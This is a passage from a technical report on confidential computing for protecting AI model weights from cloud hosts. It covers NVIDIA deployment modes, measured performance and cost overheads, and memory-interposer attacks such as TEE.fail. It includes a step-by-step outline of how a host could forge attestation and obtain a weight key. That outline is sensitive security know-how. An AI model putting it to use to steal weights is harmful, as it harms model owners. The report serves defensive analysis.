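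Unencrypted memory on Grace would put the model at risk even if the weights spent only seconds there. An owner could decrypt the file in small pieces and erase each one after sending it to the GPU, but the key would still have to be in memory during the process. The host already stores the encrypted file, so if it captured the key, it could decrypt the entire model later. Grace's memory chips are soldered to the board, which makes them harder to tap than removable modules, though a host with its own laboratory could still tap them.

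#### Which clouds have committed to it

Google is the only large cloud that NVIDIA's announcement links to a specific system. ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (2026), a Russian trade report based on an NVIDIA post, says that Google will be one of the first to offer confidential computing across a rack on bare-metal instances such as the A4X Max, but gives no date. It also says that Google's Vera Rubin instances should open in Europe in November 2026, but not that they will have a confidential mode.

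Sina also lists CoreWeave, Azure, Nebius and Nscale as clouds that support NVIDIA's confidential computing in general. That could mean CVMs or containers, so it is not evidence that they have agreed to offer bare metal. Cisco, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Lenovo plan to sell servers with the technology, which a smaller cloud provider could buy, as could a company with its own data centre. The AI developer Cohere plans to use the mode in one of its products.

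### Three deployment modes against the four adversaries

NVIDIA now offers confidential virtual machines, Confidential Containers and Confidential Bare Metal. The table covers the case where the model owner holds the weight key and runs its own verifier. Otherwise, an administrator with access to the host's key vault could bypass any of the three.

| Adversary | Confidential virtual machine | Confidential Containers | Confidential Bare Metal |
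|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue administrator | Can stop or delete the machine, but reads only ciphertext | The same; a fixed policy also keeps Kubernetes administrators out of the running program | Has no account on the server, but may control its management controller |
| Intruder in the hypervisor | Reads only ciphertext under SEV-SNP or TDX; has much better chances under plain SEV | Reads only ciphertext | Finds no host hypervisor, so has to attack the firmware or the owner's own system |
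| Technician with a probe | Finds encrypted main memory, which an interposer may still defeat | The same | Finds encrypted memory only if the processor provides it; on Grace this is uncertain |
| The company as a whole | Writes the firmware inside the CVM and owns the hardware | Owns the hardware, but the owner can build the firmware and kernel | Owns the hardware and controlled its firmware before the rental |

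Bare metal removes the most valuable target for an outside intruder, but it gives the model owner more to defend. On a shared cloud, Microsoft or Google maintains the layer beneath the virtual machine and has large security teams to protect it. A developer that rents bare metal has to secure the operating system, its updates and its remote access itself. An intruder who gets into that system may reach the weights directly, because no CVM separates them from the rest of the server. A frontier developer may manage this well, but a small company would probably be safer with Confidential Containers, which keep the CPU's isolation and leave fewer closed parts in the CVM.

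None of the modes protects much against the company acting as a whole, because it has physical possession of the hardware. Bare metal may protect slightly less against it than a CVM on an AMD or Intel server, if main memory on Grace turns out to be unencrypted. In the other two modes, the host has to defeat AMD's or Intel's protection before it can read anything from the CPU.

### Hosts that design their own hardware

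Amazon designs the isolation hardware in its Nitro system and signs the attestation for Nitro's enclaves, so a customer who doubts Amazon has no evidence from another chip maker to check its claims against. By contrast, on Azure's H100 machines and Google's A3, AMD or Intel vouches for the CPU and NVIDIA for the GPU.

Google has moved partly in the same direction with the TPU 8tx, a confidential version of its own AI chip. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* (November 2026), Google paired the chip with AMD processors, probably because Google's audited confidential software runs only on x86 chips. A model owner who uses the TPU 8tx relies on Google for the accelerator that holds the weights, but gets independent evidence about the CPU.

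## What the protection costs in speed and money

Confidential computing reduces a server's output by anywhere from about 1% to more than half, depending on the software and the load. Published tests consistently show that the GPU itself computes at nearly normal speed. The losses come from the encrypted paths into and out of the GPU, so workloads that use those paths most often slow down the most.

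Most of the tests come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. NVIDIA makes the GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* comes from Phala, which runs a confidential AI platform, and Asad and Grunseid work for another vendor. Tinfoil, which serves models inside TEEs, published Verma and Drean's (2026) comparison of inference engines in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* The exception is a test by staff at Anonym, Mozilla's advertising subsidiary, on a Google Cloud server. The vendors have still reported some very poor performance, usually alongside a fix of their own.

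### A model of the time per step

An inference server works in steps. In each step it produces about one token for every request in the batch, which is the group of requests it is handling together. With confidential computing on, the time for a step is roughly:

T = C + B/R + nd

C is the GPU's computing time, B is the number of bytes transferred between the CPU and GPU, and R is the speed of the encrypted link. In the last term, which covers fixed delays, n is the number of transfers and launches, and d is the delay for each. A launch is a CPU command that starts one small program on the GPU.

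C barely changes, though the other two terms change a great deal. On a B300, *The Serialized Bridge* measured large matrix multiplications at 99.8% of normal speed, and a chain of 96,000 of them took 0.1% longer. A test that mainly exercised the GPU's memory ran 9% slower.

| Operation | GPU | Normal | Confidential | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy from CPU to GPU | B300 | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s | *The Serialized Bridge* |
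| Copy from CPU to GPU | B200 | 51.6 GB/s | 3.5 to 10 GB/s | Asad and Grunseid |
| One launch | B200 | 3.5 µs | 15.7 µs | Asad and Grunseid |
| One launch | B300 | 7.4 µs | 26 µs | Verma and Drean |

Producing text moves only a few kilobytes per token, so B/R is tiny and launches cause most of the delay. Asad and Grunseid checked this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, on one B200, using the inference engine vLLM and a batch of eight. vLLM makes about 185 launches per step, and each takes about 12 µs longer than normal, so the predicted delay is 2.2 ms. The measured step time rose by 2.3 ms, from 4.5 ms to 6.8 ms, which cut the server's throughput by a third.

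The same delay matters less in a big batch, because C grows with the batch while nd stays about the same. Asad and Grunseid project that the step would take only about 15% longer at production batch sizes. The slowdown is proportionally largest for small batches and for small models, whose steps are short.

An engine can also reduce n by recording a sequence of launches as a "CUDA graph" and replaying it with one command. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, confidential computing made the step 2.4 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one.

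### Loading 400 GB of weights

Loading a model is the opposite case because B is very large. *The Serialized Bridge* measured 11.26 GB/s on a B300. At that speed, copying a 400 GB model, about the size of Qwen 3.5, takes 35.5 seconds, compared with 7.2 seconds at the normal 55.48 GB/s. At Asad and Grunseid's lowest figure, 3.5 GB/s, it takes nearly two minutes, but elsewhere in their paper they put the speed at about 10 GB/s and do not explain the difference.

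These times assume everything goes through one GPU's link. But 400 GB needs at least two B300s, and each GPU has its own encrypted session, which runs on its own CPU core. With 50 GB going to each of eight GPUs, the copy could take under five seconds. Storage might then be the slower part, because a disk that delivers 10 GB/s takes 40 seconds to read the file in either mode.

Loading software can cause far more delay than the link. vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, a 59 GiB open-weight model, onto a confidential B300, though the link could have carried it in under six. Phala's own loader took 8.4 seconds. It uses several CUDA contexts, which are separate sessions with the GPU, because copies within one context have to queue while separate contexts can copy at the same time. It opens and prepares these contexts before the load begins. The paper's abstract calls the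 difference a 34-fold slowdown in loading, but both loaders ran in confidential mode, so the ratio compares the loaders and doesn't show how much the protection slows loading.

An owner that keeps one model loaded for weeks will hardly notice any of this, but it matters to a service that swaps several models in and out of the same GPU or adds servers when demand jumps.

Cache offloading also moves a lot of data, and the user waits while the server copies an old conversation's key-value cache back from main memory. *The Serialized Bridge* restored 1.1 GiB per request on a B300 and found that the wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 ms. The difference in link speed accounts for only about 84 ms of the increase. Turning off one scheduling option in vLLM cut the wait to 413 ms, so nearly all of the increase came from the restored cache competing with the server's other traffic for the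 same channel.

### Hopper results

According to the blog post *GPU Confidential Computing*, a 2024 study of the H100 by Zhu and colleagues found that the overhead "remains below 7%" for most requests and approaches zero for larger models and longer texts. Hang Yin of Phala co-wrote the study and, later, *The Serialized Bridge*. The result is now mainly of historical interest because newer tests on the same GPU have found higher overhead.

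*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) describes the Mozilla test. The researchers rented a Google Cloud A3 machine with one H100 and sent it requests at a fixed rate of ten a second for Mistral-7B and five a second for Qwen3-30B-A3B. They do not name the inference engine. With the protection on, the first token took 21.8% longer to arrive for Mistral and 27.8% longer for Qwen3.

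The paper reports throughput drops of 17.7% and 21.1%, but it calculates them as a percentage of throughput with confidential computing on. As a percentage of normal throughput, the baseline used in the other tests, the drops are 15.0% and 17.5%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models may need more spare capacity, since Qwen3 did worse. The cost model supports a different explanation. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, fewer than Mistral's 7 billion. Each step should therefore involve less computation, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of its time. Verma and Drean's results on one H200 fit this explanation. A model that used all its 8 billion parameters lost 8% of its throughput, while one that used all its 70 billion lost 1%.

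An average loss also understates the slowdown when a server is nearly full. With Qwen3, the confidential machine reached its limit at 32 simultaneous requests, while the normal one kept improving up to 40. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds on the confidential machine and 2.9 seconds on the normal one. Wang and colleagues advise reserving 15% to 25% more capacity and then testing with real traffic. A service sized from a test at light load would run out of capacity earlier than expected.

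### How much of the loss comes from software

Adding up the three terms is right for confidential mode but overestimates the time on a normal GPU, where the terms overlap. After each step the GPU sends the new tokens back to the CPU, a copy that may be only a few hundred bytes. Normally the inference engine requests this copy and carries on preparing the next step. With confidential computing on, the request blocks until the copy is complete, so the GPU sits idle while the engine waits.

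This waiting explains most of the worst results on a single Blackwell GPU. When Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3-8B on a B200 with an unmodified release of SGLang, another inference engine, it lost 34% to 39% of its throughput. The fix is to move the copy to a separate worker thread, so the engine can keep running while that thread waits. With that and related patches, a 72-billion-parameter model lost less than 1%.

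*The Serialized Bridge* tested several other explanations on a B300 before reaching the same conclusion. Its profile of vLLM traced almost the whole slowdown to 1,138 small copies, each of which took 1,389 µs instead of 32. A patch that stopped vLLM from reserving new memory for every copy, the apparent cause, didn't help, so the copies were probably waiting behind other traffic. Turning off vLLM's overlapped scheduling did help, because the engine no longer attempted simultaneous operations on a channel that handles only one at a time.

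| Model, on one GPU | GPU | Software | Simultaneous requests | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | B200 | SGLang as released | 16 to 64 | 34% to 39% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | B200 | SGLang, overlap off in both modes | 16 to 64 | 1.7% to 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | B200 | SGLang with patches | 1 to 32 | Under 1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | B300 | vLLM, default | 128 | 21% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | B300 | vLLM, overlap off in confidential mode | 128 | 9% |
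| Gemma 4 31B | B300 | vLLM, default | 8 | 11% (long texts) to 22% (short texts) |

The remaining 9% for Qwen3.6-27B comes from working without overlap, which also slows a normal server. With overlap off, a normal server was only about 1% faster than the confidential one. *The Serialized Bridge* also tested a worker thread, which got within 8.3% of normal speed at 512 simultaneous requests, but Phala's access to the B300 ended before anyone could repeat the run. The paper's other B300 figures also come mostly from single runs, so they are more reliable evidence of large differences than of small ones.

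Models that use only some of their parameters for each token lost more throughput, 25% to 28%. The smallest loss in the paper, 1.1%, came from GPT-OSS-120B at a fixed rate of 1.19 requests per second. Even a slowed server keeps up at that rate, so the throughput figure hardly reflects the slowdown.

Verma and Drean compared engines and also traced most of the slowdown to software. On Blackwell, the delay between tokens grew by about 1% with an engine that NVIDIA had adapted to confidential computing (its own TensorRT-LLM or its patched SGLang). With unmodified vLLM, the delay grew by about 30% under heavy load and by more than 100% with few requests.

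Some standard ways of speeding up a server also work badly in confidential mode. Programmers usually "pin" main memory, locking it in place so that the GPU can fetch data directly. In confidential mode, copies using pinned memory on a B300 fell to 4 to 11 GB/s, compared with 15 GB/s for ordinary copies. Speculative decoding, in which the server guesses several tokens and checks them together, adds communication between the CPU and GPU. It raised the overhead of confidential mode on one Blackwell GPU from between 21% and 26% to about 70%.

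### Several GPUs and the loss of multicast

Splitting a model over several GPUs adds a further slowdown, because the traffic between them must also be encrypted. Asad and Grunseid found that encrypted NVLink on B200s kept 82% to 89% of its normal bandwidth, depending on how the GPUs copied the data. That is slightly less than the "(near) line speeds" promised in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* Small messages slowed down more, with the delay rising from 3.7 to 14.5 µs.

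If a model has 100 layers and the GPUs exchange results twice per layer, an extra 10 to 15 µs per exchange adds 2 to 3 ms to every step. Asad and Grunseid attribute the delay to encryption. That is doubtful, because Verma and Drean measured almost the same delay on Hopper GPUs, which send plaintext over NVLink in this mode. Verma and Drean suspect that the firmware does some fixed work before each exchange.

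Blackwell also loses NVLink multicast in confidential mode. Normally, each GPU sends its partial results once to the NVSwitch, which adds them up and returns the total to all the GPUs. But a Blackwell switch is outside the trusted area and handles only ciphertext, which it cannot add up, so the GPUs have to spend some of their computing power on the additions. If eight GPUs pass the numbers around a ring, each also sends 1.75 times as much data as it would have sent to the switch. Hopper's Protected PCIe mode can keep multicast because it lets the switches handle plaintext. Blackwell's exchanges are slower partly because it protects the data better, by keeping plaintext away from the switches.

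The operator can avoid some of this traffic by splitting the model over fewer GPUs. Asad and Grunseid served MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model, with a patched version of SGLang and 32 simultaneous requests. Confidential computing slowed eight B200s by about 3% and four by 1.5%. The four GPUs produced 94% as many tokens as the eight.

Answer length mattered more. With a 1,024-token prompt, eight GPUs lost 14.4% when the answer was 256 tokens long but only about 1% to 4% when it was 2,048. The GPUs exchange a large amount of data while they read the prompt, and a long answer spreads the resulting delay over more tokens.

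### A 2% loss or a 61% loss

NVIDIA's 2026 article on Blackwell gives a headline figure of 98% of normal performance for Qwen3.5-397B, while another report gives a 61% loss for the same model.

NVIDIA ran the model on a B300 server with Intel TDX and SGLang, at between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests. Confidential computing reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%. Only two of the fourteen settings reached the headline figure of 98% of normal throughput, and the average was about 96%. The loss is still small, and NVIDIA lists its hardware, software versions and patches.

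The larger number appears in gentic.news' *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported*, which the outlet labels AI-generated. The article cites a GitHub ticket from the European cloud company Verda, which the research firm SemiAnalysis passed on. It attributes the slowdown to the loss of multicast but doesn't give Verda's GPU count, SGLang version, number of requests or baseline. Verda sells confidential Blackwell servers, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the slowdown.

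The most likely difference is the software. Released versions of SGLang need multicast to add partial results and do the next calculation in one fast operation. Without it, they fall back on slower, separate operations. NVIDIA's test included a patch it wrote to let the combined operation use ordinary shared GPU memory instead. The switch cannot add ciphertext, but a patched engine does not need it to, so the loss need not be permanent, although gentic.news calls it permanent because multicast is a hardware feature.

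The two tests may also have had different baselines. NVIDIA ran its normal server without SGLang's option for symmetric memory, which speeds up exchanges between GPUs. *NCCL Release 2.27.3*, the release notes for NVIDIA's communication library, describes special routines for this memory that can use multicast. NVIDIA reports that they make small and medium exchanges up to 2.5 times as fast on an eight-GPU server. NVIDIA's normal server was therefore already running without one use of multicast. If Verda's normal server had the option on, its measured slowdown from confidential mode would look larger. NVIDIA's test doesn't compare confidential mode with the fastest normal configuration, which a customer would need to know the full slowdown.

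Verda's figure of 61% is believable for unpatched software. Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6, another large model, on eight B300s and found that unmodified vLLM lost 57% at four simultaneous requests and 32% at 128. Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3.5-397B itself on eight B200s, using patched SGLang and arranging the model so that the GPUs exchanged less data. They lost 11.1% with prompts of 4,000 tokens and 1.9% with prompts of 32,000. An owner with patched software can reasonably plan for a loss of a few per cent on long prompts and around 10% on short ones, and treat Verda's figure mainly as a warning about running an engine as released.

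### Training

Confidential computing slows training more than well-tuned inference, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data in every training step and there is no long answer to spread the overhead over. All of these tests used eight GPUs.

| Model | GPU | Type of training | Throughput lost | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters | B200 | 16-bit numbers | 12% | Asad and Grunseid |
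| 41 billion parameters | B200 | 8-bit numbers | 20% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Llama 3.3 70B | B300 | Fine-tuning all weights | 21% | Verma and Drean |
| Llama 3.3 70B | B300 | Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 30% | Verma and Drean |
| Gemma 4 31B | H200 | Fine-tuning all weights | 18% | Verma and Drean |
| Gemma 4 31B | H200 | Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 32% | Verma and Drean |

Training methods that need less computation lose a larger share of their speed in confidential mode. Using 8-bit numbers or training only a small add-on shortens the computation but leaves much of the time spent on communication and on launching GPU work unchanged. In confidential mode, 8-bit training of the 41-billion-parameter model was slower than 16-bit training, at 18.0 seconds per step against 15.8.

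### Price per hour and per token

Verda's *Confidential compute for sensitive AI workloads* lists a confidential B200 at $9.32 per GPU-hour and a B300 at $11.92, both at half price if the customer accepts interruptions. Phala's *NVIDIA B200 with Full-Stack TEE* offers a B200 at $5.63 with a six-month commitment. Verda's page doesn't list a price for the same server without the protection, so it is unclear whether Verda charges extra for it.

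Even with no surcharge, lost throughput raises the cost of each token. If the server loses a fraction L of its throughput, each token costs 1/(1 − L) times as much. A 4% loss raises the cost by about 4%, while a 61% loss makes each token 2.6 times as expensive.

In Asad and Grunseid's test of MiniMax-M2.7 with 128 simultaneous requests, eight B200s produced 5,717 tokens per second in confidential mode and 6,042 normally. Verda charges $74.56 an hour for eight B200s, so confidential mode would raise the cost of a million output tokens from $3.43 to $3.62. These figures are rough, since Verda's servers use AMD processors and the test used Intel's, but 19 cents is little to pay to protect a model that cost many millions to train. The number of GPUs affects the cost much more. At 32 simultaneous requests, serving the same model on four GPUs instead of eight would cut the cost per token by nearly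 half.

An owner may not always have to rent a whole server. *The Serialized Bridge* reports two customers using confidential computing side by side on one B300 server, each with two GPUs connected by working NVLink. However, the host's software divides the server, and neither customer could check through attestation which program had done this or how the switches would route their traffic.

### Debugging, restarts and updates

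Engineers have fewer tools for diagnosing a slow confidential server. NVIDIA's profiler still runs but doesn't trace GPU work, because a detailed trace could leak protected data. The usual timer for GPU operations becomes unreliable and can return negative times. Inference engines use this timer at startup to choose the fastest version of each operation, so its errors directly affect speed. NVIDIA's patches replace the timer with a different clock.

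Benchmarks can also be wrong. Asad and Grunseid first measured a 16% loss on a workload that actually lost 2%, because an earlier test had left the GPU in a bad state. They now reboot before every measurement.

According to Verda's *Confidential Computing*, a customer can't restart a confidential machine from inside it, and has to shut it down and start it again through Verda's console or programming interface so that the CPU can measure it again. Updating the operating system's kernel changes that measurement, so the owner has to update its key-release policy before the restart. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation takes or how long the virtual machine takes to start, so their results leave out part of the delay after a crash.

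Large services often process prompts on one group of servers and generate answers on another, which requires moving key-value caches quickly over the network. Confidential mode prevents direct transfers between GPU memory and the network card, so the caches must go through the CPUs, which is slower. Asad and Grunseid expect this to make such services harder to build, but they did not measure the effect.

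## Physical attacks by whoever holds the machine

Most customers of confidential computing want protection from a cloud's software and from individual employees, and they trust the cloud to keep its hardware physically secure. A bank that keeps customer records in a confidential virtual machine (CVM) can reasonably assume that Google or Microsoft won't attach spying equipment to its own servers. A model owner that wants to keep its weights from the cloud provider can't assume this, because the provider owns the building, hires the guards and decides who may open a server.

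In 2025 academic researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that break the CPU side of confidential computing with an interposer between a memory module and its slot. TEE.fail matters most for weights because it works on recent servers and lets an attacker forge the evidence that a key broker checks before releasing the key that decrypts the weights.

### Why encrypted server memory leaks

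AMD's and Intel's server processors encrypt a CVM's memory with AES, in modes called XTS and XEX. For a 16-byte block P stored at address a, the processor writes roughly

C = E_M(P ⊕ T_a) ⊕ T_a

Here M is the memory key, E_M is encryption with that key, and T_a is a mask that depends on the address. The mask makes equal data look different at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes with time, so writing the same 16 bytes to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) calls this determinism a major root cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

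Suppose a program stores either 0 or 1 at some address, depending on one bit of a secret key. Someone watching the memory traffic can't decrypt the two possible ciphertexts but can tell them apart. Once they learn which ciphertext stands for which value, they can read the bit. Programs that sign messages do something similar many times, because the secret key determines which table entries they look up. Cryptographers write these programs so that their timing doesn't depend on the key, but that doesn't hide the stored values.

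This encryption also doesn't protect against replay, because the processor keeps no record of which version of a block is current. If an attacker puts back the ciphertext that was at an address an hour ago, the processor decrypts it normally and uses the old data. The attacker could use this to undo a change that a program had made, such as revoking someone's access.

Intel once sold processors with stronger memory protection. SGX, its older kind of TEE, protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines. On desktop chips, SGX encrypted data differently on every write, but it could cover only 512 MB of memory. Intel gave up SGX's integrity and replay protections to cover 1 TB on servers, according to Chuang, Seto and colleagues in *TEE.fail*.

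### Three attacks on memory modules

Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven in Belgium, uses an interposer that behaves normally while the server starts. When the attacker flips a switch, the interposer redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, which lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents (The Hacker News, 2025). KU Leuven says the device costs under 50 euros and requires only limited physical access to the motherboard. Intel and AMD had issued software fixes for BadRAM, the same team's earlier attack, but the researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix Battering RAM, according to SecurityWeek.

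WireTap's interposer only reads memory traffic. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used it to extract an SGX attestation key, with second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000. Anyone with such a key can pass off an ordinary computer as genuine SGX hardware.

Intel's 2025 security announcement *TEE.fail* describes both attacks as specific to third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory. TDX first shipped on the next generation, which uses DDR5, so on Intel servers neither attack reached the CVMs that work with NVIDIA's GPUs. In October 2025, the universities behind WireTap and the company Synkhronix published the TEE.fail attack, which reaches those CVMs.

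| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Processors | Third-generation Xeon; AMD processors with DDR4 | Third-generation Xeon | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 |
| Protection broken | SGX, SEV-SNP | SGX | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| What the interposer does | Redirects memory traffic | Reads it | Reads it |
| Equipment cost | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
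| What the researchers obtained | Data from protected memory | An SGX attestation key | The key that certifies an Intel machine's attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD CVM |

TEE.fail also needs control of the server's software. The researchers could watch only one memory channel, but Intel requires at least eight memory modules for TDX, so they modified the operating system to route the data they wanted through that channel. They also had to control the timing of the protected program precisely. The host acting as a company can both install the interposer and control the software, whereas a technician with no administrator account would struggle to do the software part alone, and an intruder in the hypervisor can't install the interposer.

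Before TEE.fail, people could play down such attacks by pointing to their price. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) described an earlier attack on memory traffic, and the usual estimate for equipment of that kind was about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues call such numbers vastly overestimated. Both $170,000 and $1,000 are trivial to a large cloud provider, but the lower price puts the attack within reach of a small hosting company or a pair of dishonest employees.

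### From a stolen key to the weights

TDX evidence depends on two Intel programs that run in SGX enclaves on the server. One creates an attestation key and signs the CVM's report with it. The other certifies that key with a Provisioning Certification Key, which belongs to the machine and has its own certificate from Intel. Both programs keep their secrets in the server's ordinary memory modules.

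Chuang and colleagues extracted the certification key by observing a single signing operation on a machine whose official status was "UpToDate", meaning it had every security update Intel required. They could then create and certify their own attestation keys, and use any computer to sign whatever reports they liked.

The normal key-release sequence gives out the weight key K once the evidence has passed. A host with a certification key could get K like this:

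1. The host extracts the key from one of its servers, or from a server it has bought for the purpose.
2. On an ordinary computer with no CVM, it generates a key pair and asks the model owner's broker for K. The broker replies with a fresh nonce n.
3. The host writes a CPU report listing the approved program, the latest firmware and debugging turned off. In the field that the CVM would normally fill in, it puts H(n ‖ pk), the hash of the nonce and its own public key. It signs the report with an attestation key it has certified itself.
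4. It obtains a report containing n from a genuine NVIDIA GPU in CC mode.
5. The verifier finds valid signatures, a fresh nonce and the expected measurements, so it issues a token.
6. The broker encrypts K with the host's public key. The host decrypts K and then the weight file, which has been in its storage all along.

No CVM runs during the attack, and the weights never have to reach a GPU. Running the verifier and keeping K on the owner's premises, otherwise the safest arrangement, doesn't prevent the theft, because the verifier works correctly but receives false evidence. Anyone, not only the host, could do the same with a copy of the encrypted file and a key from any accepted machine, unless the owner restricts which machines may request K.

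The researchers defeated the kind of checks a weight-key broker relies on, though they didn't attack such a broker. They targeted dstack, Phala's kit for running containers under TDX, and presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two dstack applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection. The attack worked because nothing tied the GPU's report to a particular CVM.

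#### Whether binding the GPU would help

A deployer can tie the two reports together. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that puts the GPU's report inside the TDX report before a broker releases the key to the CVM's disk. If attestation fails, the CVM doesn't start and the disk stays encrypted. Later requests must also come from the same IP address, which makes it harder to copy the disk to another machine. This check is weak against a host, because the host controls its own network.

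This binding stops a dishonest operator from borrowing another GPU's report only if the CPU report is genuine, because someone who forges a CPU report can put any GPU report inside it. A cloud host has little need to borrow a report anyway, since it owns thousands of genuine GPUs. In NVIDIA's design, the CPU side receives K first, so a host that impersonates the CVM gets the weights before the GPU is involved.

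The accelerator-only design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe would be more secure, since a false CPU report alone would not be enough to get K, but NVIDIA's current GPUs don't work this way.

#### Taking secrets from a genuine CVM

Making Intel's signing enclaves safer would not necessarily protect other secrets in the same memory. Chuang and colleagues showed this on Secret Network, a blockchain system with a market value of $57 million. They read one node's private key directly from its enclave, without using the stolen certification key, and used it to obtain the master key that all the nodes share. They also extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a CVM on AMD's Zen 5. These processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from looking at encrypted memory but does not stop an interposer from reading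 the encrypted data on the memory wires.

A CVM that requests the weight key holds a similar secret, the private half of the key pair it made for the broker's reply. The host carries that reply and can keep a copy. If the host could also read the private key from memory, it could decrypt the reply and get K, even with genuine reports from a correctly bound CPU and GPU. Nobody has demonstrated this against a weight key, and it may be harder with a key that the CVM uses only once, although a single signing operation was enough to expose Intel's certification key.

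This method works less well against the weights than against the keys. A 16-byte block holds eight two-byte weights, so there are up to 2¹²⁸ possible blocks, too many for an attacker to list. The ciphertext may be useful in other ways. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights through ciphertext side channels. But a host would be more likely to go after the weight key, which is only 32 bytes long and gives an exact copy of the whole model.

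An attacker can sometimes forge attestation without an interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports using software alone to extract the root secret behind attestation on AMD's older Milan processors.

### What Intel, AMD and NVIDIA have changed

Neither CPU maker has changed the encryption on existing chips. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no microcode update can alter the memory encryption engine. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD states that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel likewise left its earlier position on such attacks unchanged in its announcement.

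After Battering RAM, Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically, and it has since offered Platform Ownership Endorsements, which are signed statements of who owns a server. It also recommended Total Memory Encryption – Multi-Key (TME-MK), which has an integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. That mode may help against an interposer that redirects traffic, but it can't help against TEE.fail, which only reads traffic. Chuang and colleagues carried out TEE.fail on a fifth-generation Xeon.

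Progress on binding has been partial. Intel's combined CPU and GPU check and the draft token from staff at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA both still depend on the CPU's report. There is no public sign that NVIDIA has changed the GPU's own report since TEE.fail.

NVIDIA's stated aims are also hard to reconcile with those of its CPU suppliers, AMD and Intel. Nertney and Mandakolathur count interposers on server memory among the basic attacks that CC mode should stop, but NVIDIA depends on the CPU makers to protect that memory, and both say they don't defend against this attack. A model owner who read only NVIDIA's paper would expect protection that neither CPU maker claims to offer.

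### The argument over scope

The vendors have reasonable grounds for excluding physical attacks from their threat models. AMD published that exclusion years before Battering RAM, and server TEEs are meant for data centres whose operators handle physical security. TEEs still stop many other attacks, including a hypervisor copying a virtual machine's memory. Defending against every probe would make processors slower and more expensive, and most customers don't need that protection.

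Chuang and colleagues answer that many people use TEEs because they don't want to trust the operator. Their main examples are blockchain networks that let anyone join with a server in any location, as long as the server passes attestation. One of them, BuilderNet, helps assemble blocks for Ethereum and handles millions of dollars a month. A malicious operator there could extract secrets and trade ahead of other users without being detected.

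The researchers and the vendors mostly agree on the facts. The researchers advise TEE users in their poster to make sure that they trust their cloud, and the vendors' exclusion of physical attacks amounts to the same advice. For a model owner that doesn't want to have to trust the host, this is close to an admission that the product doesn't do the job. A server with one of these CPUs also can't satisfy RAND's SL4 benchmark, which requires the TEE to include protection against physical attacks.

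### Defences when the host supplies the guards

The oldest defence is to control who reaches the server. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention restricted entry, vetted technicians and isolated management networks. Cameras and a two-person rule would hinder a rogue technician, who has to install the interposer, run the attack and remove the interposer. These measures don't protect against an attack ordered by the host itself, because the guards work for the host. The owner of the weights could instead rent a locked room, put its own servers in it and hire its own guards, but then it would no longer be relying on a host in the usual sense. Occasional inspections would achieve less, because the host needs the interposer only once and the stolen key keeps working after the interposer is removed.

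#### Proof of where the machine stands

Flashbots, an Ethereum research company, points out that an attestation report looks the same whether the server is in a large cloud's data centre or in a garage. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding evidence of location. The cloud provider would certify the TPMs, the chips that record how a server started, in its own data centres. The verifier would then compare the TPM's record with the measurements in the CVM's report to confirm that both came from the same machine.

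This would block someone using a stolen certification key to forge reports from an ordinary computer elsewhere. Rezabek and colleagues built a version on Google Cloud's bare-metal servers with TDX. It doesn't yet work with SEV-SNP, which lacks comparable measurements of a running CVM, so it wouldn't cover Azure's H100 machines.

The design treats the cloud provider as a disinterested third party. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by tampering with its own servers. That seems right for theft on the company's own initiative, but it is much less convincing when a government secretly orders the theft. In either case, a host that wanted the weights could attack a machine in its certified data centre and still truthfully prove the machine's location.

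#### Lists of approved machines

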